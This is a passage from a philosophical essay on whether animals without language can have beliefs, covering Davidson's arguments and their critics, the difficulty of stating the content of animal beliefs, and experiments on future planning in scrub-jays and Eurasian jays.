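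Davidson treats surprise as evidence of thought, and he draws on a story from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a sort of superdog from another planet who lives alone and has no language. We watch him through a one-way mirror. One day he finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again, more slowly, with the same result. He paces, sits staring ahead for a quarter of an hour, then suddenly jumps up and collects a much larger pile of wood. In the hotter fire the metal softens. Weiss concludes that Arthur has been reflecting on his own beliefs. Davidson objects to the loaded words in the story but agrees with Weiss's general approach, because if Arthur really is surprised, he has both beliefs and thoughts about them.

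Davidson gives the example of believing that he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He argues that to be surprised, he must not only lose the belief but also notice that his beliefs have changed. He then comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He says a creature without beliefs could be startled but not surprised. Since any ordinary belief may turn out false, he thinks anyone with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and must therefore have the concept of belief.

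Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of psychology, explains surprise without the concept of belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a mechanism in the head that takes in two contents, *there is a coin in the pocket* and *there is no coin in the pocket*, and reacts because they conflict. The body releases chemicals that heighten alertness, the eyes widen, and attention turns to the empty pocket. On his account, surprise is awareness of these changes. The mechanism compares the contents of the creature's beliefs without having to represent them as beliefs.

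Davidson could answer that Carruthers has described an elaborate way of being startled. He can reserve the word "surprise" for cases in which someone recognises their own mistake, but then he has to show that every believer can be surprised in this demanding sense, and the coin example doesn't show that. As he describes the case himself, a belief can disappear without surprise when the evidence turns against it. Why couldn't a creature have beliefs that only changed in this way? Searle and the philosopher Michael Tye object in much the same way that beliefs must be open to revision, but the believer doesn't have to be aware of revising them.

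In later papers Davidson relies less on surprise. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, thinks Davidson's deeper point is that telling things apart differs from getting them right or wrong. A snail reacts differently to different things, but we don't suppose it has opinions. Davidson doesn't think training is enough for getting things right or wrong either. He compares house-training a dog or a child to fixing a bath so that it won't overflow, since neither process teaches that overflowing is *incorrect*.

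Murphy gives a good example of Davidson's worry. The hammer orchid has a lip that looks like a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. The mating produces no young wasps, but this doesn't show that the wasp has made a mistake, because nothing he does distinguishes wanting offspring from wanting to mate. By contrast, a man who made love to a plant because he took it for a woman would have a false belief.

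But Malcolm's dog is somewhere between the wasp and the man. He is after the cat, and if she showed herself in the maple, he would presumably leave the oak at once. This gives us a reason to say that he was wrong about where she was, though perhaps not that he *knows* he was wrong. Davidson requires that knowledge too, but none of his examples shows that a creature must be able to notice its errors to make them.

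### Two speakers and one object

Even if belief requires the concept of belief, Davidson still has to show that this concept requires language. A belief can be true or false, so anyone who has the concept of belief must have the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks about them. Davidson calls this idea the concept of objective truth. It matters for other attitudes too, since, as he writes in *Externalisms*, whether our hopes or fears are realised is an objective question.

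Speech is enough to show that someone has this concept. If a woman says the coin is in the drawer and her husband says it isn't, they can disagree only if each takes the other to be talking about the same coin and the same drawer, and sees that one of them must be wrong. But Davidson has to show that speech is necessary. He admits that he doesn't know how to, and he offers an analogy instead of a proof.

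Davidson says that if he were bolted to the ground, he could tell in which direction things lay but not how far away they were. Because he can move, he can triangulate. He can look at an object from two places and, if he knows the distance between them and the angle at each, work out how far away the object is. Davidson thinks that our sense of objectivity comes from another sort of triangulation, which needs two creatures. Each responds to the same object and to the other's response, and "the base line formed between the creatures by language" gives them the idea of how things really are.

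Murphy illustrates the idea with two monkeys of a kind that screams and climbs a tree when a lion comes. Each learns to treat the other's scream as it would treat a lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees this wrong response, and the two might develop a way of responding to wrong responses. A lone monkey who failed to climb would suffer for it, but nothing would give it the idea that it had made a mistake. But the monkeys in this example have alarm calls and no language. If they can get the idea of a mistake in this way, language isn't necessary for it; otherwise, we still need to know what language adds. In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991), Davidson says that merely observing another creature doesn't provide the concept of objectivity and that only communication can, because we must be aware that we share thoughts and a world with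 others.

Ludwig objects that one thinker can supply both points of view. In his example, a person sees what he takes to be a man standing on a hillside, but two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree. He also believes that men don't turn into trees and that trees don't take root in a few minutes, so he can't keep all his beliefs. He has every reason to think he was wrong about the man, without anyone else telling him. Davidson's own analogy seems to support Ludwig, because a surveyor can triangulate alone by walking between two places.

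Davidson's best reply draws on Wittgenstein's private diarist, who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Davidson thinks a solitary creature is in the same position as the diarist, because without a second person there is no basis for calling any of its reactions wrong. But the diarist has only his own impression to go on, whereas the man on the hill can discover a mistake without anyone's help, by walking up to the tree and touching it.

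Robert Lurz argues that even two creatures could triangulate without speech. According to Davidson, triangulating means comparing one's own beliefs with another's, so each creature must be able to ascribe beliefs to the other. We ascribe beliefs to dogs every day based on their behavior. Davidson thinks these ascriptions are unjustified, but we still make them, and Lurz asks why one animal couldn't do the same with another. Davidson would presumably answer that we can do it only because we have sentences to express the dog's supposed beliefs. That may be true, but it assumes that thinking about thoughts requires sentences, which is what the triangulation analogy was meant to support.

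In *Davidson on believers*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Adina Roskies points out another problem with triangulation. Before I can compare my view of the world with yours, I must already take you to be part of the world, and not just part of how things seem to me. So I can't get the distinction between the world and how it seems to me by comparing views with you, because I need that distinction before we begin.

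### What the dog is looking at

Davidson also uses triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing and not another. When a dog reacts to his master's raised hand, the causes include the hand, the light travelling from it, the stimulation of the dog's eyes, and whatever annoyed his master. Davidson thinks we could never say which of these the dog is responding to by looking at the dog alone. If a second creature reacts to the same thing, we can trace a line back from each of them, and the lines cross at the hand, not at anybody's eyes. Davidson again requires that the two creatures communicate, so adding a second dog does not settle what a dog without language is responding to.

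Ludwig shows that two creatures' reactions can have more than one common cause. When two people watching the news cry out at the same moment, the picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal, the events in the studio, and the distant flood or election being reported. Any common cause has causes of its own, so adding a second creature never narrows the candidates to one. It does rule out what happens in one viewer's eyes, but a single creature's behavior can rule that out too. A dog who ducks away from a hand, whichever side it comes from, is keeping track of the hand, even though the pattern in his eyes is different each time.

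### Infants and the meaning of "concept of belief"

Roskies also argues that Davidson's argument looks sound only because "concept of belief" can mean different things. She begins with a strong sense, in which a creature has the concept only if it can ascribe false beliefs to others and understand how they were misled. Psychologists have traditionally found that children can do this from the age of about four. But a child of two or three can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs. So belief does not require the concept of belief in this strong sense.

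In the weakest sense, having the concept of belief is just understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. That is a more plausible condition on having beliefs, and Roskies thinks it is what Davidson had in mind. But she sees no reason to suppose that it takes language, since infants and monkeys react when something they expected doesn't happen. In an intermediate sense, a creature with the concept must be able to ascribe beliefs to others, but need not fully understand how beliefs can be false. Roskies regards the evidence here as less settled, but says that Davidson needs to argue that language is necessary and doesn't.

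She may infer too much from the infants' reactions. If Carruthers is right, a creature can react to a disappointed expectation without understanding the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. But this doesn't help Davidson. If such reactions do show a grasp of that difference, then grasping it doesn't require language. If they don't, surprise no longer gives us a reason to think that believers need the concept of belief. He could still say that infants are only startled, but then he has to say that they believe nothing.

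Davidson opens "Rational Animals" by stating that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature. We may call the infant rational because she will probably become so, or because she belongs to a species whose members do, but Davidson regards this as a choice of words that does not change how she differs from an adult.

Few people will object to the claim that a week-old infant has no thoughts. A harder case is a child of fifteen months who understands a handful of words and is looking for her ball. Davidson allows that there are borderline cases and explains how a child gets past them. In a passage that Couto quotes, he describes a teacher who rewards the child for making the right sounds in the right situations. At first this involves only causes and effects, and the child's states count as thoughts only when they have become complex enough. Holism fits this picture quite well,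 because if beliefs depend on one another, a child can't acquire them one at a time. Wittgenstein says something similar in *On Certainty*, where he writes that light dawns gradually over the whole. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), Davidson adds that we have ways of describing mindless things and ways of describing thinkers, but no good way of describing what comes between.

That is a reasonable thing to say about the child, but it is hard to see why Davidson shouldn't also say it about a dog looking for his ball. The child will learn to talk and the dog won't, but what she will be able to do next year doesn't settle what she thinks now, and Davidson has already said that belonging to a talking species makes no real difference. If there is something between having thoughts and having none, the dog may be there too, and "he is afraid his master will beat him" may be as close to the truth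 as anything we could say about him.

### No thoughts, or no way of finding out

Roger Fellows's "Animal Belief" (2000) defends Davidson. In the opening, which Couto quotes, Fellows distinguishes whether a cat literally believes that there is a mouse in the house from whether saying so is useful for prediction. He denies that the usefulness of saying so is evidence that the cat believes it, and he gives new arguments for both of Davidson's main premises, that belief requires the concept of belief and that this concept requires interpreting speech. David Beisecker replied in 2002 that the new arguments hadn't persuaded him, and that he doubted the strategy of giving the concept of belief such a special place. Couto cites Beisecker in connection with the suggestion that a creature might be aware of error in a simple way before it has any concepts. If that is possible, a creature could treat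 some of its own responses as wrong without having an idea of belief, and the question Fellows worked hardest on would lose most of its interest.

Couto then uses Fellows's distinction to defend a milder reading of Davidson, in which he never meant to deny that animals think and argued only that we can never confirm it. On this reading, Davidson can agree with a remark the philosopher Stephen Stich borrowed from his young son, that animals have beliefs a little bit, and a little bit they don't.

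The milder position is easier to defend, but it doesn't match what Davidson says in "Rational Animals". In a note, he says he is arguing that only creatures with language can think. In the main text, he says that a thought exists only where there is a sufficiently complex pattern of behaviour, and that he believes only speakers have such a pattern. Searle supposes that Davidson is arguing from a mere lack of proof, but Davidson denies this. His claim is about what thoughts are, and if he is right, the dog has no hidden thoughts that we are failing to detect.

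The milder position would not bring him closer to Wittgenstein either. On that position, the dog may fear a beating, whether today's or tomorrow's, but we could never establish that it does. For Wittgenstein, however, the dog's cowering is already a criterion of its fear.

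## The view that animals have thoughts we cannot put exactly into words

Mentalists think that dogs really have beliefs, desires and fears, and that these differ from ours only in degree. Their main reason is that we explain dogs' behavior the same way we explain people's, and about as successfully. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, puts this case as strongly as he can before arguing against it. In his example, a man sees his wife put some beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, while eating salty potato chips, he says that he would like a beer and gets one. It is hard to imagine explaining this without mentioning what he wanted and where he thought the beer was. The same story fits a dog if we drop the remark and change the beer to a bone.

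Such explanations rest on a rough theory that everybody uses. Perception gives a creature beliefs, and these lead to further beliefs. Hunger, thirst and pain give it desires. A dog who wants to eat and believes there is a bone in the next room will usually want to go there, but he may stay put if he also believes he will get an electric shock, or he may forget about the bone. Scientists may one day explain what dogs do without mentioning beliefs or desires. If they do, Stich thinks it would be remarkable if nobody could adapt the new theory to people, since we share so much ancestry and behaviour with dogs.

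Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that neither a belief nor a desire explains behaviour alone. Behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Without other constraints, we could explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable belief and desire. An animal that screams at an eagle might want to eat the eagle and think that the scream will kill it. A dog who cowers might want a beating and think that cowering is how to get one. Bennett answers that we can check what an animal can perceive, and that its basic desires stay much the same unless something we can trace, such as a large meal, has changed them. The dog who cowers also yelps when the stick hits him and keeps away from it on other days, so he does not want a beating.

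### What it takes to have a belief

Philosophers who accept this case disagree about what it commits us to. According to Fodor and Carruthers, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common-sense functionalism, a dog who believes that the cat is up the tree has a brain state that causes behaviour in the way we expect a belief to. Parts of that state stand for the cat, the tree and the relation of being up something. Fodor concludes that thinking is done in a *language of thought*, an inner code with its own grammar, which a dog could have without understanding any English. Robert Stalnaker objects that ascribing beliefs would then be far more speculative than it is. Someone who looks out of the window and says that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree doesn't seem to be guessing how the dog's brain is organised.

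Dennett sets a much lower standard, on which a creature has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Nothing in its brain has to correspond to any one belief. In this respect, beliefs are like a centre of gravity, which helps us predict when a chair will tip over but is not a physical part of the chair. The usual objection is that this standard is too low, since we can predict a thermostat quite well by supposing that it wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes that it is colder.

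In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen suggest that a creature has beliefs only if its response to what it registers can vary with what else is true of it, which would exclude the thermostat. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid. If we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do next, whatever else is true of it. The piping plover, a shorebird that lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, is more flexible because it can learn which people are harmless, but once it has taken someone near the nest for a predator, it has only one response.

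A belief, by contrast, doesn't lead to any particular action. Two men may both believe that the sun is shining, but one goes to the beach to get a tan while the other stays home because he is worried about skin cancer. Starzak and Newen call such states *decoupled*, and think that the more decoupled a state is, the more it is like a belief. A dog who has heard his master at the door may run to meet him, drop the slipper he was chewing, or hide because he has damaged the roses. His behavior is much less fixed than the ant's, which gives us a reason to take his beliefs seriously before we have decided what beliefs are made of.

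### The cat and the small furry object

It is hard to say exactly what the dog believes. Suppose a woman looks out at dusk and sees something small and furry in the tree. It is her cat, but she thinks the cat is asleep upstairs. She believes that a small furry object is in the tree but not that her cat is, even though the same animal would make both beliefs true. So a report of a belief can get the facts right and still misrepresent how the believer thinks of them. Philosophers call a report *opaque* if replacing one description of a thing with another can turn the report from true to false, and *transparent* if the replacement can't affect its truth.

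We could ask the woman what she thinks is in the tree, or see whether she goes for a ladder, but the dog only barks. His barking fits equally well with the belief that the cat is in the tree, that a small furry object is in the tree, or that the cat is in the tallest thing in the yard. Couto imagines that Fido's owner is the President of the United States. When Fido wags his tail at the door, we could say he believes that his owner is home, or that the President is. "The President" is obviously wrong as an account of how Fido thinks, but "his owner" may be wrong too, because Fido knows nothing about ownership.

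Davidson argued that only speech could justify the fine distinctions we make when we report what people think. He used the problem of rival wordings only to make us less confident that we know what we mean when we speak of a dog's beliefs. He meant his main argument, about the concept of belief, to prove that dogs have no thoughts.

This should also worry defenders of the intermediate view. They refuse to say that the dog fears a beating tomorrow because his behaviour can't distinguish this fear from similar ones. But how does he show fear that his *master* will beat him, rather than fear that the tall man who feeds him will hit him with that thing? If his behaviour must settle every word in the clause, we can't use "master" or "beat" to describe his fear any more than "tomorrow", and the lingualist is right.

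Stich illustrates the difficulty with another dog called Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then paws at the spot. Stich questions whether Fido believes that there is a bone there, because Fido has no idea what bones do inside an animal and would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. A plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein might fool him, and nobody could explain to him what was wrong with it. Stich says that we would not credit a person this ignorant with beliefs about bones, and we can raise the same doubts about meat, yards and burying. We therefore face a dilemma, since beliefs seem to explain Fido's behaviour as well as they explain people's, but we can't say what any of his beliefs are.

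Stich's diagnosis is close to Davidson's holism. We can comfortably say what someone believes only if we can assume that he shares a broad network of beliefs with us. Davidson requires the surrounding beliefs to be mostly true, whereas Stich requires that we share most of them. Starzak and Newen find the same idea in Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. The comparison is fair in one respect, because giving the lion words would not help us understand him if we did not share the life in which he used them.

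The example of the bone is less convincing than it looks. A two-year-old has never heard of the middle ear and would mistake the plastic bone for a real one, but we readily say that she thinks there is a bone in the dog's dish. Stich calls Fido's ignorance irremediable, whereas the child's can be remedied, but here too what she will learn later doesn't settle what she believes now.

Stich thinks that our ordinary idea of a belief combines two features that nearly always go together in people. A belief plays a certain role in producing behaviour, and it has a content that we can express. Fido has states that play this role, but we cannot express their content. If we call these states beliefs, we must accept beliefs that we have no way of counting as true or false, because we normally judge whether a belief is true by looking at the sentence that gives its content. If we don't, whether a state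 is a belief will depend on how closely its owner resembles us. A scientist of the distant future who taught a theory we couldn't begin to follow would then have no beliefs about it, which is absurd. The ordinary idea doesn't settle which option to choose, so Stich doesn't conclude that animals have no beliefs, and he was happy to leave the matter with his son's "a little bit".

### Saying what the thought is about

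If two wordings of the dog's belief predict its behaviour equally well, Dennett needs no further fact to decide between them. Someone who thinks that beliefs are structured states in the brain will suppose that there is such a fact, even if nobody knows it yet. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held this view.

In a 1973 passage that Stich quotes, Armstrong discusses the belief that Wittgenstein allowed a dog could have, that his master is at the door. Armstrong thinks we should take the report of this belief as transparent, which means that it identifies what the belief is about but leaves open how the dog thinks of it. On his view, the dog has one concept that picks out the man we call his master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to more or less the same pairs of things as our word "at". Finding out what these concepts are may require "generations of work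 by animal psychologists".

We often talk about people in this way. Starzak and Newen borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which Davy comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy has no idea that she is Mexican, but the report still explains his tears, probably because the father can guess how Davy thinks of her, perhaps as the lady who shouted at him. If the mother had described the teacher as the owner of the green house on the corner, the father would have been puzzled. So a transparent report explains behaviour best when we have a rough idea of how the believer recognises the thing the belief is about, as we usually do with a dog and his master.

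Stich objects that Armstrong needs a looser way of talking than English provides. When we report a belief, we can sometimes replace one description of a person with another description of the same person, but we can't replace one predicate with another just because they apply to the same people. Suppose Jones believes that the chairman of his department will sit in on his class. Suppose also that the people who will sit in are exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born in captivity. But Stich admits that this objection is superficial, since Armstrong could introduce a new verb that worked as he wanted.

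His more serious objection is that even if animal psychologists had a complete list of the shapes, textures and smells that set off Fido's interest in bones, and so knew exactly which objects fall under his concept, they still couldn't finish the sentence "Fido believes that there is ... in front of him." They couldn't write "a bone", for the reasons already given, and they couldn't copy in the list, because that would credit Fido with a knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry.

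One could answer Stich by making up a word. Allen and Bekoff, and also José Bermúdez, propose that we define the words in our reports so that they attribute no more to the animal than its behaviour requires. We might say that Fido believes there is a *fidobone* in front of him, where a fidobone is anything he would treat as he treats bones. We can then say what he will do without implying anything about anatomy. Stich could fairly reply that we still haven't described how the thing seems to Fido. Carruthers says that we can't *co-think* an animal's thought, and a new word won't change that. But our inability to think Fido's thought doesn't show that he has none, or that we know nothing about it.

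### Narrowing the choice

We can do better than Davidson suggests, even without new words, because he considers what the dog does on one occasion, and experimenters can arrange others. Allen and Bekoff recommend studying what an animal treats alike and what it tells apart. Suppose that we tie an old fur muff to a branch and the dog ignores it. He ignores squirrels too, but he barks at a hairless cat. Then the belief that a small furry object was in the tree does not explain his earlier barking. We can learn this from the pattern of his responses but not from any single bark, just as we would have learned something about the woman at the window from the ladder.

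Bermúdez also tries to fix the content of beliefs by asking what makes actions succeed. A belief and a desire together lead to an action, and the creature believes roughly whatever must be true for that action to satisfy the desire. If Fido wants his bone and digs beside the tree, he will get it only if it is there, so he believes that it is there. This excludes many silly wordings of the belief. It also allows us to say that Malcolm's dog, who barked up the wrong tree, had a false belief, whether or not he could ever have found out.

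But we cannot choose between "the cat" and "the small furry object" on the basis of success alone, because they are the same animal and climbing the tree would get the dog to both. We would have to know whether he is after a cat or would be content with anything small and furry, and we would need the muff to find that out.

Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, takes the problem more seriously than most defenders of animal minds, and thinks nobody has yet rebutted the argument he finds in Stich and Davidson. The argument claims that ascribing beliefs to an animal is empty unless something counts as its believing one thing rather than another, and that nothing counts as this in a creature without language. Glock accepts the first claim but denies the second. He thinks we can exclude one content after another by studying what the animal needs and what it is capable of. Some uncertainty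 remains, which he calls an "imponderability of the mental", but he doesn't think it prevents us from ascribing beliefs.

Starzak and Newen think we can show that an animal has beliefs of some kind from how flexibly it uses information, before we know what any of those beliefs are. That may well be true, but it doesn't help us with §650, which is about one particular fear. We need Glock's method of exclusion or something like it for that.

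Glock explains in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* that the wording never feels quite right because, as holism suggested, our words have connections that go beyond anything in the dog's life. When we say that the dog believes his master is at the door, the words carry implications about employment and carpentry that we don't intend and nobody thinks we intend.

### Thoughts that no sentence fits

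Jacob Beck, a philosopher at York University in Canada, doubts that a better vocabulary would solve the problem. Beck (2019) compares putting an animal's thought into words to describing the *Mona Lisa*, which we can do approximately but not precisely. He means that animals' thoughts have a different structure from our sentences, not that animals think in pictures.

Quantities are the clearest case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Beck used pigeons' ability to compare quantities to argue that some mental content does not consist of concepts. A pigeon may be able to tell that one group of things is larger than another without counting either. Its state is perhaps more like a mark on a rope than a numeral. If you stood against a rope and marked your height on it, the mark would carry information about your height, but not in the words "one metre seventy-three",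 and you might be unable to tell whether it or a second mark very close to it was more accurate. Beck mentions the philosopher John Haugeland's proposal that such analog representations are distinctive because we can't copy them with perfect precision.

People may have such thoughts too. In a passage that Starzak and Newen quote, Beck says that people distort such representations of their own when they put them into words. For example, you see at a glance that there are more people on one side of a hall than on the other. Asked how many more, you say "about twenty", but what you saw didn't include that number. If our reports of our own thoughts are sometimes this rough, it seems unreasonable to dismiss reports of dogs' thoughts for the same fault.

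Beck's point fits thoughts about how many, how far and how long much better than it fits some others. It is not clear that it fits the belief that the master is at the door, which doesn't seem to be a matter of more or less.

A different argument about structure is a problem for Fodor and Carruthers. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that a thinker must be able to recombine the concepts in its thoughts. He called this requirement the *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is rich can also think that Anna is rich and that Ben is tall. If Fido's thoughts have parts, as Fodor believes, and Fido can think that he is chasing the cat, he should also be able to think that the cat is chasing him. Elisabeth Camp doubts that many animals have thoughts that recombine this way.

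The example is not ideal, because cats do chase some dogs, and those dogs have good reason to think so. The general worry is that an animal may be able to use a representation in connection with food but not anywhere else. A pigeon's representations of quantity may be limited in a similar way. Suppose it can judge that ten is fewer than twenty and eleven is fewer than twenty-two, but not that ten is fewer than eleven. It can then use each of these quantities in some comparisons, but not in every comparison that could be formed from them.

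Starzak and Newen treat recombination, like decoupling, as a matter of degree. The grey parrot Alex, trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could classify an object by any of five colours, four shapes and three materials, which makes sixty possible combinations. Alex is an awkward example of a creature without language, since Pepperberg had taught him to answer in English words. But some dogs can fetch any of about two hundred objects by name, and so can connect one action with many things. These dogs fall far short of what Evans requires, but it is less obvious that we should therefore deny that they think at all, especially since few people can do much with the thought that the cat is divisible by three.

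### Whether "tomorrow" is only an inexact word

We accept "master", "door" and "cat" in descriptions of a dog's thoughts, even though these words are never quite right. A mentalist could say that we should accept "tomorrow" too, because the dog does have a fear about tomorrow and the English word merely fits it badly.

The words "master" and "tomorrow" differ in how they affect what has to happen for the dog's fear to come true. If the cat is in the tree, a dog's belief that it is there is true whether we call it a cat or a small furry object. Likewise, if the dog's master beats him, then the tall man who feeds him has beaten him, so our choice of wording hardly matters. But a beating today and a beating tomorrow are different events, and a fear of one can come true while a fear of the other does not. "Master" describes in our terms somebody the dog already has in mind in his own way, whereas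 "tomorrow" adds a condition to the fear, and something about the dog has to justify adding it.

This also answers the worry that the intermediate view must reject "master" for the same reason it rejects "tomorrow". Its defenders should require the dog to show what his fear is about, but they can accept different descriptions of it.

Armstrong's transparent reading does not let us say that the dog is afraid of tomorrow's beating, even if the master has decided to beat him tomorrow and the next beating he gets will in fact be that one. We could say that Davy thinks the Mexican teacher is strict because Davy had met his teacher, so there was a particular person for his thought to be about. The dog has not yet experienced tomorrow's beating, and nothing from it has reached him. He is afraid of being beaten, but not of that beating in particular. It would be different if he had some sign of when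 the beating was coming and could recognize it as such a sign.

Bermúdez would deny that the dog can have a thought about tomorrow, however we word it. He argues that a creature can think about a thought only by holding it in mind as a sentence, so animals without language can't think about thoughts. He also holds that reasoning about what was, will be or might be the case involves thinking about thoughts. Presumably, to think "he will beat me tomorrow", one takes the thought "he beats me" and considers it as true at another time.

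If that were right, it would exclude even "his master will beat him", which is about the future, though only by a second or two, and which Wittgenstein had no objection to. Bermúdez could reply that the raised hand is part of a beating the dog can already see. But a creature could also think about a time more simply, by thinking of an event, such as a beating, as coming at that time, without considering any thought and asking when it is true. It could do this if its representations included when things happen as well as what and where.

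The place for time need not contain anything as exact as a date. Beck's magnitudes suggest how rough it could be. If a dog had a state that varied with how long he still had to wait for something, "tomorrow" would be a poor translation of one range of that state, just as "about twenty" is a poor translation of what you saw in the hall. The mentalist's excuse would then be a good one. The dog would also have to be able to use this state for walks and visitors as well as beatings, or it would be hard to separate the time from the beating.

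Starzak and Newen give the example of a three-year-old who believes that her uncle Bob will come tomorrow. She can't define "uncle", and children of that age often use "tomorrow" for any day that isn't today. They say we make allowance for this because we always understand a report of a belief relative to what creatures of that sort can generally do. Nobody takes the report to mean that she could find the day on a calendar. But the allowance covers only how well she understands the day. For the report to be true, she must still have some thought about a visit that has not happened yet, and the picture she has started to paint for Bob shows that she does.

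In a maze with eight arms, rats can learn that if there is ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in another arm at midday. Starzak and Newen conclude that a rat combines a kind of food, a location and a time of day in a single structured state, and they express its belief as "I will find chocolate in arm7 at midday." The experiment is better evidence that the state has this structure than that it is about the future, as the word "will" implies. At midday, the rat only has to remember what it found that morning and go to the right arm. It need not have thought about midday in the morning. To show that it had, it would have to do something in the morning that was worth doing only because of the chocolate to come, such as leaving some of the ordinary food uneaten.

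## Whether an animal can act with tomorrow in view

Many animals do things in autumn that help them only in winter. Birds fly to warmer countries before the cold arrives, and bears hibernate before the food runs out. Yong (2008) points out in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that these animals are most likely reacting to present signs that the season is changing. Some German warblers migrate south-west towards Africa, and others migrate west to Britain. When researchers bred both kinds in captivity, the young birds headed the same way as their parents, wherever they had grown up. These birds had never seen a winter, so they could hardly have been planning for one.

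*Future planning* is more demanding, because it means acting now for a need or situation that will exist only later. The behaviour must suit the later situation, and nothing the animal needs or perceives now should be enough to explain it. It should also change if the later situation or its timing changes. The warbler's flight suits the winter, but the bird would set off in the same direction however mild the winter was going to be. The requirement about timing matters most for Wittgenstein's dog, because its behaviour can be directed at tomorrow in particular only if the dog would have acted differently for something due the day after tomorrow.

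### Storing food on a full stomach

A person who has just eaten a big lunch can still go out and buy food for dinner. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, no other animal can act for a need it doesn't feel at the time. Defenders explain apparent exceptions either as fixed patterns of behaviour, like the warbler's, or as responses to a current need. In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis made the broader claim that other animals can neither recall particular events from their past nor consider what may happen beyond the immediate future. If they are right, premise 3 of the ability argument holds, since no animal without language does anything that could show fear of a beating tomorrow.

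Much of the evidence against them comes from the western scrub-jay, a member of the crow family that hides food and retrieves it later. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment on what these birds remember about their stores. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes how the jays first learned that wax worms, their favourite food, go bad after a while but peanuts keep. The birds then hid worms in one side of a tray and peanuts in the other. They searched the worm side more when they got the tray back after four hours than after 124 hours, a little over five days. So they seemed to know what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

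Zentall doesn't think this proves that the jays remember hiding the worms. They may just update what they know about the worms, so that after five days they know the worms over there are bad without thinking back to when they hid them. Bennett said much the same about the dog someone had kicked the day before.

Memory matters here because remembering and looking ahead seem to go together in people. According to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, amnesic patients who can't remember their own past can't think about their future either.

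### Breakfast in the wrong room

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Clayton and two colleagues at Cambridge tested whether jays would provide for the next morning. They housed eight scrub-jays in cages with three rooms in a row. In the evening they gave the birds powdered pine nuts, which a jay can eat but can't hide, and then left them without food overnight. In the morning they shut each bird in one of the two end rooms for two hours. They always served breakfast in one of these rooms and never in the other. For the rest of the day the birds could eat what they liked.

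This went on for six days, so each bird spent three mornings in each room. On the sixth evening the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts and opened both end rooms, which now each held a tray of sand. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, the birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. If the birds had no preference, a difference this large would turn up about one time in fifty.

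Because of the powder, the jays had never been able to hide anything in these rooms, so they had never been rewarded for hiding food in the right one. They also weren't short of food when they did hide nuts. Science News' *Bird Plans* mentions that they could eat their fill and still have some left.

Raby was not satisfied, since the jays might have put food in one room because they associated it with hunger. So in a second experiment every bird got breakfast every morning, peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other. When the jays could hide both foods, they put more of each in the room that had lacked it. Neither room had left them hungry, so an association with hunger couldn't explain this. According to Science News, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth thought at the time that the study unambiguously met the criteria for planning.

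The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, however, concerns what an animal wants, and a jay that has just eaten pine nuts may still want more. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton relied on the fact that a jay that has eaten a lot of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. They fed the jays one food before the birds hid their stores and another before the birds recovered them. A jay that filled up on peanuts before hiding food would therefore want peanuts again when it came back. On the first trial the jays hid less of the food they had just eaten, but on the second and third they switched to hiding the food they would want later.

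Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, report a similar result for a European relative of the scrub-jay. These Eurasian jays prepared for two different future desires while feeling a conflicting one. The study was partly a reply to critics. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis had objected that the scrub-jays showed no preference for storing the food that would become more desirable. If that is right, the scrub-jays may not have been acting for a future desire.

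### Habits that would look the same

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses two ways of explaining these results without any thought about the future. Caching means hiding food to eat later. On the first explanation, called mnemonic association, a jay that digs up a good meal remembers having hidden it and becomes keener on hiding that food in that place. This fits the behaviour of Correia's birds well, because they began by storing what they wanted at the time and changed only after they had recovered food once and found out what they wanted at that point.

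But it can't explain Raby's results, because her jays hid food only once, on the last evening. Shettleworth herself suggested that those results might be due to compensatory caching, a tendency to hide a food in places where the bird hasn't usually found it. Wild American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before they bury them. Spreading food around would stop a thief who raided one place from getting everything, but that needn't be the jay's reason for doing it, just as the advantage of leaping isn't the gazelle's reason for leaping. Neither explanation accounts for all the published experiments, but Amodio and colleagues point out that the two together do.

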